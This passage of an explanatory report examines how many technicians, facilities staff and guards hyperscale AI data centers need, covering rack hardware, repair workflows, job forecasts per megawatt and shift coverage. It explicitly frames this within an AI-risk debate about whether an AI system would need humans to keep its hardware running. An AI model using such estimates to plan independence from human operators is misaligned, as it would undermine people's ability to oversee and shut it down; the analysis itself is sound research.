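# Technician staffing and hands-on labor in hyperscale AI data centers

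## What people do inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the computers companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier cluster is a group of tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, networked to train or run the most capable models. The largest sites now draw about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

Software does much of the daily running of an AI data center, such as assigning computing work, monitoring temperatures and restarting machines that hang. People do the hands-on work of swapping failed parts, re-plugging and cleaning cables, and maintaining power and cooling equipment. The number of people a cluster needs matters to towns that hope for jobs and to companies trying to hire. It also matters to a debate about AI risk, in which some people argue that an AI system would need humans because its hardware would soon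 stop without them. Whether they are right depends on what breaks, how quickly someone has to get to it, and what happens if nobody comes.

### From the chip to the rack

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing in an AI data center. They sit on boards inside compute trays, which are flat computers that slide like drawers into a tall cabinet called a rack. *Hardware*, chip designer NVIDIA's guide to its GB200 rack, lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, for a total of 72, and nine switch trays that connect the GPUs through a bundle of copper cables at the back. Pipes called manifolds carry liquid to metal plates on the hottest chips, while fans cool the drives and network cards. Power shelves convert the incoming current and feed it to a metal bar that runs the height of the rack. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts (kW). It has leak detectors because water and electronics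 share the cabinet.

Data center technicians install, re-plug, diagnose and replace computing and network hardware. SpaceXAI trains the Grok models on its Colossus supercomputers around Memphis. Its job advertisement, *Data Center Operations Technician*, covers racking, cabling, troubleshooting and repair tickets. The duties also include keeping the warehouse inventory, which dedicated parts handlers may do at larger sites. SpaceXAI wants applicants who can lift 75 pounds and work both day and night shifts.

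The site's own technicians may not be able to do every repair. In its service manual for the GB200 rack, NVIDIA (2025) offers customers only three kinds of replacement part to fit themselves: power supplies, the modules that manage the power shelves, and cache drives. Customers have to ask NVIDIA for instructions on replacing anything else. Lenovo sells a liquid-cooled rack with similar trays, and its *Hardware replacement procedures* reserves work on the compute trays and the power bar for trained technicians. Manufacturers therefore send field engineers to many sites, though some large operators train their own people.

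A failed power supply is easy to replace. A GB200 rack has eight 33 kW power shelves, and any four can carry its load, so the rack keeps running during the repair. A technician finds the unit with the amber light, pulls it out, and pushes in a new one until it clicks.

### The hall, the network and the cooling

Racks stand in rows in a data hall. *Infinite scale* (2025) describes Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, where each rack draws about 140 kW and each row 1,360 kW, so a row holds roughly ten racks. Microsoft stacked the halls on two floors to keep the cables between racks short.

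AI data centers contain a great many cables. In the GB200 rack, each GPU has its own connection to the wider cluster network, and more links connect the switches to one another. The longer links use optical fiber, and a small plug at each end, called a transceiver, converts electrical signals to light and back. Dirt on the end of a fiber can make a link fail or "flap" (drop in and out). Finding and cleaning dirty fiber ends is one of the fiddlier parts of a technician's job.

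The liquid leaving the racks carries heat to pumps, heat exchangers and chillers, and eventually to the outside air. Facilities technicians run this plant and the building's power equipment. SpaceXAI's *Facilities Operations Technician* job posting lists pumps, chillers, cooling towers, generators, batteries and switchgear, and calls for daily inspections and round-the-clock cover. The coolant needs little attention if all goes well. Microsoft designed the Fairwater loop to run on its first fill for more than six years, with the coolant replaced only if the water chemistry deteriorates.

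Cooling failures leave very little time to respond. Fluidstack's *Staff Mechanical Operator* (2026), a job advertisement from a company that builds and operates AI data centers, warns of densities at which "minutes of cooling loss mean thermal shutdown of GPU clusters". It asks for someone who can make decisions "when the runbook runs out", meaning when the written procedures no longer cover the situation. A failed pump may need immediate attention if no spare takes over, while a failed GPU can wait.

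Sensors and small industrial computers control the machinery, opening valves, setting pump speeds and raising alarms for the people who watch it. Controls engineers design and tune these systems, and controls technicians do much of the physical work on them. *Controls Technician (Physical Infrastructure)* (2026), a job advertisement from SpaceXSI, the name used in newer Colossus advertisements, lists duties that include replacing relays, fuses and faulty sensors, wiring control panels, and confirming that a circuit is dead before anyone touches it. An operator elsewhere can read an alarm, but someone on site has to replace a failed sensor.

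### Power, and the people at the fence

Electricity usually arrives at high voltage at a substation, where transformers step it down. Switchgear, a set of switches and breakers, then distributes it and cuts off circuits that develop a fault. In a conventional data center, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load during an outage until diesel or gas generators start. Facilities technicians inspect and test this equipment, often with outside electricians for the high-voltage work.

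Not every AI site has the full set of backup power equipment. Microsoft left out on-site generation and UPS for the GPUs at its Atlanta site because it judged the local grid reliable enough to give 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. This lowers cost but sacrifices some resilience, and it removes a good deal of equipment that staff would otherwise maintain.

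Other sites generate their own power. The research group Epoch AI tracks OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, using satellite images and filings. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records gas turbines beside the second building and a substation of about 1,000 megawatts (MW). Colossus also has gas turbines, and SpaceXSI's *Director, Power Plant Operations* is in charge of them. These sites need plant operators who can start, watch and repair turbines, which is a different trade from running a data hall.

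Security guards are the last permanent group. They control who gets in, and these controls can delay emergency repairs. After a major outage in 2021, Facebook had to send engineers to its data centers to reach equipment directly, and Data Center Knowledge reports that the physical access controls delayed them and prolonged the outage.

### One fault, from alarm to repair

Suppose a GPU in one tray starts to fail. NVIDIA sells software called Mission Control that handles the first stages of the response. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the software checks each machine every five minutes for missing memory modules, overheated GPUs, network links that are down, and log entries showing that a GPU has stopped responding to the rest of the machine. Operators can also switch on checks before and after every job. If a machine fails one of these, the software marks it "drain" so that the scheduler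 sends it no more work. A job that was about to start there goes back in the queue for other machines. A training job already under way may have to restart from its last saved state, which software can also handle.

A second routine also runs every five minutes and looks for drained machines. It sorts them by symptom, runs diagnostics, attempts a recovery and tests the tray again. If the tray passes, it can return to service without a technician visiting it. If it fails, the software gathers the logs and, for customers enrolled in the service, opens a support ticket with the manufacturer.

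To replace a compute tray, a technician powers it down, unplugs its cables, slides it out of the rack and sets it on a lift. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* gives an example of the next steps. With the tray out of the rack, the technician caps the coolant connectors and drains the tray into a container, using compressed air for about five minutes to push out the liquid. The technician then fills the tray with nitrogen at 25 pounds per square inch, and a tag records the pressure and type of coolant. The tray goes back to the manufacturer in a padded carton. The technician also moves the boot drive, the cache drives and several small control modules from the old tray to their proper slots in the new one.

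Once the new tray is installed and cabled, software takes over again. It updates the firmware, corrects the boot settings, runs validation tests and makes the machine available to the scheduler again. A tray that fails the tests stays out of service until a person finds out why it failed.

To replace a failed switch tray in a GB200 rack, technicians have to power down the whole rack, which stops 72 GPUs, and someone has to start the diagnostic routine by hand. On NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin rack, which the company lists as available now, operators can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. NVIDIA has also removed the cables and hoses from inside the compute tray, and says assembling one takes five minutes, down from nearly two hours. The time saved per repair is probably smaller, because assembling a tray isn't the same as exchanging one in a working data hall, but it's clear enough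 that repairs are getting quicker.

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence of repairs for network faults in Microsoft's data centers. On the first ticket for a bad link, a technician usually reseats the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the next ticket calls for cleaning. A link of 800 gigabits per second can use eight fibers in one cable, and the technician has to inspect each of them. If the fault persists, technicians replace the transceiver, then the cable and finally the network card or switch.

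People also cause some faults. A technician who pushes cables aside to reach one port can disturb the links next to it, and Hong and colleagues give this as one reason operators rarely service hardware that still works.

Software can begin diagnosing a fault within minutes, while a physical repair in Microsoft's data centers usually takes days, or hours if it is urgent. That delay is tolerable because losing one tray removes only four GPUs, less than a thousandth of one percent of a cluster of 550,000. How fast such losses accumulate matters more, and that depends on the failure rate.

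### Builders, installers and operators

Published job numbers for a single site can differ widely, partly because some count construction workers and others count permanent staff. *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (Rumage, 2026) gives 6,400 construction workers for Abilene and estimates of 100 to 1,000 permanent jobs. For Google's Kansas City campus, the figures are 1,000 construction workers and 200 permanent jobs.

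Builders pour the concrete, put up the halls and install the heavy electrical and cooling plant. Most of them leave when the construction ends.

Commissioning and installation crews come next, in waves, as each building nears completion. SpaceXSI's *Electrical Commissioning Technician* (2026) describes a job that involves checking wiring point by point, testing switchgear and generators, helping to train the operating staff and traveling between sites. Other crews bring in the racks and connect them. OpenAI has advertised for a senior network technician to get the network running at Abilene, then move on to later campuses once Abilene is operating steadily.

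The permanent operators who stay are data center technicians, facilities technicians, controls staff, parts handlers and guards, plus plant operators where the site has turbines. They don't all work for the same company, so a headcount from any one employer would miss some of them. OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute*, for example, works in Abilene five days a week and coordinates repairs with Oracle, which owns the chips, and with the manufacturers.

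In practice, the three workforces overlap on a campus for a long time. Abilene's first building went into operation around September 2025, and Epoch AI puts the last two of eight at November 2026, so operators were repairing machines next to a construction site for more than a year. SpaceXAI has listed jobs for both night-shift construction superintendents and operations technicians at Colossus. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) reports that some experts think such sites are never really finished, because new phases and refits keep bringing short-term crews back. If all the builders left, the campus would stop growing, but the finished halls could keep computing. An estimate of the fewest people who can keep an existing cluster running should therefore count the permanent operators and any outside specialists they have to call in.

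### Units and a reference site

Sites report their size and staff in ways that are hard to compare, so a few definitions help. IT power is the electricity the computers alone use. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work one full-time employee does in a year, so two half-time guards make one FTE. A post is a position that someone must fill at all hours, such as one electrician on site day and night. One post takes several FTEs, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 of them.

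The calculations use a hypothetical reference site with 1,000 MW of IT power and 130 kW racks, a figure between NVIDIA's 120 kW and Microsoft's 140 kW. The number of trays and power supplies per rack follows the GB200 design.

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,000,000 kW ÷ 130 kW | about 7,700 |
| GPUs | 72 per rack | about 550,000 |
| Compute trays | 18 per rack | about 138,000 |
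| Switch trays | 9 per rack | about 69,000 |
| Power supplies | 48 per rack | about 370,000 |

Unlike any real site, the reference site uses all of its power for GPU racks and none for storage, network or CPU racks. In one of NVIDIA's newest configurations, only 16 of the 40 racks are GPU racks, holding 1,152 GPUs. That is a rather extreme case, because the configuration includes a lot of equipment for running AI agents.

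Abilene is a better check on the GPU count. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's first building has about 50,000 GPUs and 103 MW of IT power, or 2.06 kW per GPU, compared with 1.81 kW at the reference site. At Abilene's ratio, 1,000 MW would power about 485,000 GPUs, roughly an eighth fewer than in the table. The reference site therefore probably overstates the number of GPUs that need maintenance. It also leaves out repair work on everything else in the halls.

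## How many people work there per megawatt and per rack

Companies' forecasts for the largest AI campuses mostly fall between 0.5 and 1.4 permanent workers per megawatt (MW) of IT power. With 130 kW racks, that is one worker for every 5 to 16 racks, or 500 to 1,400 people at the 1,000 MW reference site. The range is wide because published job numbers count different things, often for different parts of the same campus. Operators seldom publish how many people actually work at a site, and most of the available numbers come from companies that want local support or from officials who have already given it.

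Companies often announce facility power, which has to be converted to IT power to compare sites. The usual divisors in Epoch AI's *Methodology* are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The first building has 103 MW of IT power, and eight like it would have about 820 MW, enough for 6,300 racks. If the 190 MW estimate is right, the Abilene ratios below should be about a quarter lower.

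### Abilene, from 57 jobs to 1,700

The highest published figure for permanent on-site jobs at Abilene is about thirty times the lowest.

The lowest figure comes from a tax agreement that requires the project to create at least 57 full-time jobs at an average wage of $57,600, according to city documents Bloomberg reported on in January 2025. In return, the city cut the project's property taxes by 85 percent. A developer has reason to promise fewer jobs than it expects to create, because a shortfall could put the tax break at risk.

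It isn't entirely clear what counts as one of the 57 jobs. Quartz says the agreement falls under Chapter 313, a Texas program that requires a qualifying job to provide health insurance and at least 1,600 hours of work a year. But the *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an award application by the city's economic development agency, the Development Corporation of Abilene, refers to Chapter 312 agreements, so those conditions may not apply.

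The 57 jobs probably come from an early version of the plan. The agency first announced two buildings with 100 direct jobs. The campus later grew to eight buildings, and in 2025 the city and county amended their tax agreements to allow for the extra investment and jobs. Two buildings have about 206 MW of IT power, so 57 jobs would be 0.28 per MW. Dividing 57 by the power of all eight buildings gives 0.07, which is misleadingly low. Quartz makes a similar comparison when it divides a peak construction crew of 4,000 by the 57 jobs to get a ratio of 70 to 1.

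Crusoe, the company building the campus, told Bloomberg that it expected more than 100 full-time jobs, including turbine plant operators, technicians and maintenance workers. When the plan grew to eight buildings, the Development Corporation of Abilene raised its own forecast from 100 to 400. Its *Project Radiance* (2025) gives a minimum of 50 jobs per building, which is probably where the 400 came from. Both forecasts therefore rest on the same assumption, about 0.5 people per MW, and the larger one adds no new evidence for it. The agency called its targets "intentionally conservative".

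Some sources also still use old figures. An Oklahoma State University Extension fact sheet for communities lists 100 expected employees at Abilene, but that was the forecast for two buildings.

Oracle, which owns the chips, expects a much larger workforce. In a fact sheet about its sites for OpenAI, Oracle (2025) forecast nearly 1,700 on-site jobs across the campus and a possible 600 MW expansion next door. OpenAI later dropped the expansion and Microsoft took over the adjacent site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). By August 2026, Oracle's representatives were forecasting 1,000 long-term jobs, according to Hunt, McAfee and Walden's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026).

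The loss of the expansion explains most of that drop. With the expansion, the campus would have drawn about 1,800 MW of facility power, while the campus alone draws 1,200 MW. In proportion to power, its share of the 1,700 jobs would be about 1,130.

Oracle's 1,000 is still two and a half times the agency's 400. Contractors could account for much of the difference. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, estimated that a data center of 250,000 square feet needs about 50 people, half of them contractors. Abilene has about 4 million square feet, so at JLARC's rate it would need 800 people, 400 of them employees. The match with the agency's forecast may be a coincidence, since the agency doesn't define a "direct job". But leaving out contractors can clearly halve a headcount.

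Oracle may also be counting people who install new equipment. Pitcock (2026), an Oracle senior vice president, writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that a site usually employs more than a thousand people as operations "begin, grow, and evolve", which could include a good deal of installation work. Operators replace servers every three to five years, according to slides that a Berkeley Lab researcher presented to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026). At that rate, the reference site would bring in 30 to 50 new racks every week. The people who install them may have permanent jobs, but they would not be needed to keep the existing racks running.

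*The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), The Perryman Group's economic forecast for the Abilene area, gives a still larger number: 2,350 ongoing jobs. That total includes jobs the campus would support in power supply, shops and restaurants, so it can't be used as a count of the people who keep the machines running.

Of these figures, Oracle's 1,000 is probably the best guide to the finished campus's total workforce. It is recent, covers the right eight buildings, and comes from the company that will do much of the hiring. It works out to 1.2 people per MW, or one person for every six racks. But it is a forecast, and Oracle has an interest in a high number. A reasonable lower figure is 400.

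### The same dispute in New Mexico

Oracle is also the tenant of Project Jupiter, a campus of four very large buildings in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The companies building it forecast up to 750 permanent jobs, but in January 2026 Oracle forecast up to 1,500. In the Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*, an Oracle spokesperson said that AI data centers need a much larger team to run the electrical, mechanical, server and network equipment. Oracle would also hire supply chain and security staff.

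Epoch AI projects 2,200 MW of facility power for the site, or about 1,570 MW of IT power if the divisor is 1.4. At that IT power, Oracle's forecast comes to 0.95 people per MW and the builders' to 0.48, which is almost exactly the ratio the development agency used in Abilene. Developers may count mainly the staff who run the building, while tenants also count those who look after the computers. This fits the spokesperson's account, but it doesn't fit Abilene very well, because the agency's 400 jobs there include technicians and IT professionals.

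Oracle also had a reason to give a high forecast in New Mexico, because residents had filed two lawsuits over the project's public financing and local politicians had supported the project partly for the jobs. Oracle had already forecast "more than 1,500" jobs for the site in a September 2025 fact sheet, but by January 1,500 had become the maximum.

D'Ammassa (2026), in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*, reports that the state is putting over $3 million into training for 95 hires. That is about 6 percent of Oracle's forecast, so few of the promised jobs can yet be counted as particular positions. The forecast could still be right, because Epoch AI expects construction to last until late 2028 and the state needn't subsidize every hire.

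Oracle's third large campus for OpenAI is in Shackelford County, Texas, where the developer plans 1,400 MW of IT power. Oracle forecasts more than 1,600 on-site jobs there, or about 1.1 per MW. Because the developer published the IT power, this ratio doesn't require estimating how much of the site's power goes to cooling.

Pitcock expects Oracle to hire nearly 8,000 people once its AI data centers in Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin are running. Epoch AI projects that the five campuses the article names in those states will have a combined facility power of 8,100 MW. That is about one person per MW of facility power, or 1.4 per MW of IT power, and an average of 1,600 people per campus. The Abilene forecast is now 1,000, so the total may be somewhat out of date.

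Figures for "on-site jobs" can include construction jobs as well as permanent ones. In its 2025 fact sheet, Oracle forecast over 25,000 on-site jobs across Abilene, the expansion and three new sites, but the permanent jobs it listed for the named sites add up to only about 4,800. Most of the 25,000 must therefore be construction jobs.

### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Other large operators forecast fewer people per megawatt, or give staffing numbers that are hard to match to a specific power capacity. Quartz reports that Meta expects about 500 permanent workers at Hyperion, its Louisiana data center. That would be 0.5 workers per MW if the site had 1,000 MW of IT power, and 0.25 if it had 2,000 MW.

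Staffing looks similar at Microsoft's planned campus in Pecos, Texas (Skinner, 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*). The project would add 2,000 MW, and Microsoft expects "hundreds of long-term operational roles". If that means fewer than a thousand, the campus would have fewer than 0.6 people per MW, whether the 2,000 MW refers to the computers or to the whole facility. This estimate is very loose because the company said it was still in the early stages.

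The table puts these forecasts side by side. The last column assumes 130 kW racks throughout.

| Site and permanent staff | Who gave the number, and when | What it counts | IT power, MW | People per MW | Racks per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene: at least 57 | City documents, in Bloomberg, January 2025 | Contractual minimum, probably for two buildings | 206 | 0.28 | 28 |
| Abilene: 400 | Development Corporation of Abilene, May 2025 | Direct jobs, eight buildings | 820 | 0.49 | 16 |
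| Abilene: 1,000 | Oracle, in Hunt and colleagues, August 2026 | Long-term jobs at completion | 820 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Abilene and expansion: nearly 1,700 | Oracle, September 2025 | On-site jobs, including a part that Oracle no longer has | about 1,250 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Shackelford: over 1,600 | Oracle, September 2025 | On-site jobs | 1,400 | 1.1 | 7 |
| Doña Ana: up to 750 | Builders, in Albuquerque Journal | Permanent positions | about 1,570 | 0.48 | 16 |
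| Doña Ana: up to 1,500 | Oracle, in Albuquerque Journal, January 2026 | Positions once operating | about 1,570 | 0.95 | 8 |
| Hyperion: about 500 | Meta's plans, in Quartz, July 2026 | Permanent workers | 1,000 to 2,000, assumed | 0.25 to 0.5 | 15 to 31 |
| Pecos: "hundreds" | Microsoft, in Skinner, October 2026 | Long-term operational roles | about 1,670 to 2,000 | under 0.6 | over 12 |

Future job figures for Abilene will need to be checked for which sites they cover. Microsoft's neighboring site will have 672 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. A count of jobs "at Abilene" could soon cover either 820 MW run by one set of companies or nearly 1,500 MW run by two.

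Some announcements give the investment but not the power capacity. Skinner reports 750 full-time jobs for Amazon's $18 billion of data centers in northwest Louisiana, and more than 300 for Meta's $10 billion project in El Paso. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. If Amazon's $18 billion includes the computers, it buys about 470 MW, or 1.6 jobs per MW. If it covers only land, buildings and utilities, it buys 1,500 MW, or 0.5 jobs per MW. The same calculation for El Paso gives 1.1 jobs per MW with the computers included and 0.36 without them.

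The forecasts in the table fall within that range, but the method is crude and its results are sometimes far off. Quartz reports up to 600 permanent jobs at Microsoft's $1 billion campus in La Porte, Indiana. At Epoch AI's costs, that would mean at least seven people per MW, several times the highest ratio anywhere else. Most likely, the jobs are for a larger eventual campus than $1 billion would pay for.

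State totals cause a similar problem. Amazon has announced 2,000 jobs in Mississippi, but that number covers all its data center operations there and doesn't show how many people work at any one campus.

### What surveys and employment records add

Cleared4Takeoff's *Data Centers and Workforce Readiness* (2026) cites estimates from Lightcast, a job-market analytics company, that a data center has 50 to 400 long-term staff and takes 1,000 to 10,000 workers to build. The staffing range is a sensible guide to data centers in general, but it isn't tied to power or floor area, and 400 people would be a lot for one conventional building but rather few for a gigawatt campus.

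Microsoft's record in Texas is closer to a real count. According to Bloomberg, the company reported in April 2024 that it employed 325 people across all its data centers in the state. It expected 791 by the end of 2026, but that number includes contractors. If half the workforce were contractors, as JLARC found in Virginia, the 2024 total would have been 650, and growth to 791 would be about a fifth. Calculating people per MW would also require knowing how much power those sites drew.

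Employment records provide a check that doesn't depend on company announcements. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes a study by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright of about 1,500 facilities in the United States. Because counties that attract data centers tend to be growing anyway, they compared places that got data centers with places where companies announced one and then canceled it. Over the decade after the first large data center opened, employment in data processing rose 56 percent, and the estimates imply roughly 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county.

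This is good evidence that conventional data centers employ few people, but weaker evidence about gigawatt campuses, because the data stop in 2024, before most of them opened. The data probably also miss some workers, because guards and electricians employed by contractors may be counted under security or construction instead of data processing.

Brookings has also revised the study. An earlier version covering 770 facilities found that total county employment rose by 4 to 5 percent, and the slides for Maine's council still included that result in August 2026. According to the same slides, data centers provide fewer jobs per megawatt than other industrial users, and claims of "thousands of permanent jobs" have not proved accurate. No forecast in the table is for thousands of permanent jobs at one site, but Oracle's are close enough to that to warrant some doubt.

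As Abilene's first buildings went up, DatacenterDynamics found Oracle advertising at least 35 technician positions, along with positions for three site leads and a physical security manager. These advertisements seem compatible with either 50 or 100 people per building, because they don't show how many people already work there and one advertisement can lead to several hires.

### Does staff grow as fast as power?

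Some staffing should grow more slowly than power capacity. A campus needs one site manager and one main gate whether it has two buildings or eight, and control-room operators can monitor more pumps without a proportional increase in their number. These staff savings matter because staffing one position around the clock takes four or five employees. But twice as many racks should produce about twice as many failed parts to repair, unless newer hardware proves more reliable.

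The forecasts don't show how large the savings are. The development agency in Abilene assumed a flat 50 people per building. The Perryman Group modeled about 340 jobs per building in the two-building first phase and 280 in the six-building second phase, but those totals include jobs elsewhere in the local economy.

In Oracle's forecasts, the number of people falls slightly as power rises. Abilene with its expansion would have had 1,700 people for 1,800 MW of facility power, Shackelford has 1,600 for 2,000 MW, and Doña Ana has 1,500 for 2,200 MW. This might reflect larger buildings needing fewer people, since Doña Ana has only four buildings and Shackelford has ten. It might equally mean that Oracle starts with about 1,600 people for any large campus and adjusts a little. The three sites are too similar in size to tell which explanation is right.

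Meta's and Microsoft's forecasts also suggest that very large sites need fewer people per MW. But those companies may leave out contractors whom Oracle includes. Oracle (2026) lists electricians, logistics specialists and security staff among its campus workers, alongside technicians. Staff probably does grow more slowly than power, but the difference between Oracle and its competitors is too confounded to show how much more slowly.

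Comparing staffing per rack is misleading because AI racks draw much more power than conventional ones. At one person per MW, a worker would look after 100 to 200 conventional racks, which draw 5 to 10 kW each, or fewer than eight AI racks. AI data centers therefore look very labor-intensive per rack even if they employ no more people per MW. Technicians also have much more to repair in each AI rack.

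An operator of the reference site would probably plan for a total workforce of about 1,000 people, including contractors, with a plausible range of 500 to 1,400. Far fewer would be on site at any one time, because most of them work in shifts.

None of these figures is an estimate of the fewest people who could keep the site running. Epoch AI's cost figures imply about $26 million of servers and network equipment per MW. Technicians earn $56,000 to $94,000 a year, according to the Maine slides. At one person per MW, even the top salary for a year is less than 0.5% of the price of the equipment each worker looks after. An operator would lose more from idle machines than it could save by cutting staff, so it has good reason to employ more people than it needs.

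### How this compares with building the site

Construction at its peak uses far more labor than operation does. Skinner reports more than 4,000 construction workers at El Paso, compared with just over 300 permanent staff. Person-years (one person working for one year) give a fairer comparison, because the peak crew is temporary while permanent staff work there year after year.

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes five person-years of construction labor per MW of data center capacity. Electricians account for about 1,800 hours of that, or 0.9 person-years. Navin Girishankar and Karl Smith chose the five-person-year total as an input to their model of labor demand rather than deriving it from records of finished sites. They used government data on the construction industry to divide it among the trades.

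Abilene, where Oracle reported more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day in September 2025, provides a rough test of the CSIS assumption. A crew of that size working for one year would supply 5.4 person-years per MW of facility power, or 7.8 per MW of IT power. Construction has taken more than two years, although the crew was much smaller at the start. The CSIS assumption is therefore about right, and perhaps a little low for a rushed project.

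At five person-years per MW, the reference site would take 5,000 person-years to build, or 7,000 if the rate applies to facility power. A permanent workforce of 1,000 would do that much work in five to seven years, and a workforce of 500 would take 10 to 14 years. Construction dominates the job announcements because it requires several years' worth of a site's operating labor in a short period.

Campuses that build their own power plants need more construction workers. CSIS assumes six person-years per MW of new generation. Permit applications for Project Jupiter list 2,800 MW of gas turbines, which would take nearly 17,000 person-years to build at that rate, compared with 11,000 for the 2,200 MW data center. CSIS uses one rate for every kind of power plant, so the estimate for gas turbines could be far too high or too low. The plant will also need permanent operators, and few published job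 forecasts make clear whether they include these jobs.

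## How shift coverage sets the size of the crew

Filling one position at every hour of the year takes about five employees, a ratio planners call the relief factor. Even a site that needs very few people at any moment therefore has a fairly large staff.

### One post, five employees

A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 hours a year. Three weeks of vacation, ten public holidays, a week of sickness and a week of training take up 35 days, or 280 hours, which leaves 1,800 hours of work per employee. A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.9 people, and keeping two people on site at all times takes about ten.

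Other reasonable assumptions don't change the answer much. The relief factor is 4.4 if each person works 2,000 hours a year and 5.2 if each works 1,700.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and surveys data centers, uses essentially the same method. In *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, Van Loo (2015) adds up the hours each trade needs for shift cover and maintenance, then divides by the productive hours per person. He advises against making up a shortfall with more than 10 percent overtime.

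Technicians on shift can also do maintenance, because inspection rounds and alarms rarely fill a whole shift. If rounds and alarms take half the shift, one post staffed around the clock leaves 4,380 hours a year for other work, about as many as 2.4 full-time employees would supply. But a technician halfway through repairing a pump may not be free when an alarm sounds.

| Cover for one position | Hours a year | Employees, at 1,800 hours each |
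|---|---|---|
| Every hour of the year | 8,760 | 4.9 |
| Every night, 12 hours | 4,380 | 2.4 |
| Weekdays only, 8 hours | 2,080 | 1.2 |

If everyone in a workforce of 1,000 worked rotating shifts, about 205 would be on site at any moment. In practice, many would work weekdays, so fewer would be on site at night and more during the day.

### Rosters and on-call cover

Alpha Apex Group's *How to Build a Data Center Workforce for 24/7 Operations*, a recruiter's guide, describes the common ways to divide the week. In one, four crews work 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off. At any time, one crew covers days, another covers nights, and the other two are off. Each person averages 42 hours a week.

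Four people per post are enough only if nobody is ever away. If each is away for 280 hours a year, the post is uncovered for 1,120 hours, or about 93 shifts. If the four cover those hours themselves, they work nearly 15 percent more than planned, which is above Van Loo's limit. An operator therefore needs a fifth person for the post, or one who fills in for several posts.

The main alternative is three 8-hour shifts a day, or 21 a week. Each person works five, so a post takes 4.2 people, or 4.9 after allowing for leave. Shorter shifts are less tiring, but they require three handovers a day instead of two, which gives technicians more chances to forget to mention a half-finished job. Alpha Apex, a recruiter with an interest in higher staffing estimates, recommends multiplying the basic headcount by 1.2 to 1.4 to allow for absences and departures. For a basic crew of four, this gives 4.8 to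 5.6 people per post. The lower end is close to the 4.9 calculated above.

Large AI sites seem to mix these patterns. SpaceXAI advertises for staff to cover days and nights at Colossus, while OpenAI's hardware lead at Abilene works five days a week. The advertisements don't give the number of people on each shift.

The cheapest arrangement is to have staff on site during the day and on call at night. This cuts the requirement from 4.9 people per position to about 1.2, plus the hours spent on call-outs. Van Loo describes a data center where qualified technicians came in two or three days a week and security guards watched the alarms. If something failed, the guards phoned a technician, and the site relied on spare equipment to carry the load until they arrived.

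On-call cover is good enough for a failed compute tray but much riskier for a cooling failure. John Booth, a data center consultant quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, says outside specialists often offer a four-hour response, and a hall can overheat well before that.

### What sets the minimum number of posts

The Uptime Institute sorts data centers into four tiers by how well their power and cooling withstand faults. Operators of a Tier III site can take any power or cooling component out of service for planned maintenance without stopping the computers. A Tier IV site can also survive an unexpected failure of any one component. Van Loo recommends keeping at least one or two qualified operators on site at all times for both tiers. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010) lists the practices used to rate sites, which include having one qualified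 person present around the clock and having two per shift. The rating is voluntary, so an operator that doesn't want it can ignore these practices.

A staffing minimum written for one data center is hard to apply to a campus. Keeping two operators on shift for a whole eight-building campus would take about ten employees, while keeping two in each building would mean 16 posts and take 78. The better choice depends mostly on how quickly one team can reach a fault anywhere on the site.

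Abilene's eight buildings total 4 million square feet. If they were equal, single-story squares, each side would be about 700 feet long. Two rows of four, with some space between them, would stretch about a kilometer, which takes 12 minutes to walk briskly. A vehicle would shorten the trip, but stairs, security doors and protective clothing would add time.

US safety law sets a minimum number of workers for certain jobs rather than for every shift. The federal rule on electric power work, 29 CFR 1910.269, requires at least two employees for several kinds of work around parts energized above 600 volts. These include repairs to live lines, and to dead lines if the worker could touch something else that is live. J. J. Keller's *Interpretation of the electrical power generation, transmission and distribution standard* reproduces a letter in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration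 (OSHA) applies the rule to someone installing a transformer within reach of parts energized above 600 volts. In the same letter, OSHA says a worker in an insulated lift may inspect equipment on a live line alone.

The rule probably applies to a campus's own substation and gas turbines, because it covers power installations that only qualified employees can enter. It matters much less in the data halls, where the supply to the racks usually runs below 600 volts and other OSHA rules govern the building's wiring. It also exempts routine switching if the employer can show that conditions allow one person to do it safely. One operator may therefore be able to move the load from a failed feed to a working one and leave the repair to a contractor's crew in the morning. Only a site that can't wait for that crew needs two high-voltage electricians on every shift, which means it must employ about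 ten.

Heat is the most urgent constraint, and with AI racks, cooling can fail completely in less time than it takes to walk across the campus. A 130 kW rack gives off enough heat to warm 1,000 liters of water by 10°C in roughly five minutes. *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, the Uptime Institute's annual survey (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), puts the average typical rack at 7.8 kW, leaving out the densest facilities. That rack would take about 90 minutes to heat the same water by the same amount. Real halls also store some heat in the air, pipes and metal, and the amount of water per rack varies, so these times are only a guide to the ratio.

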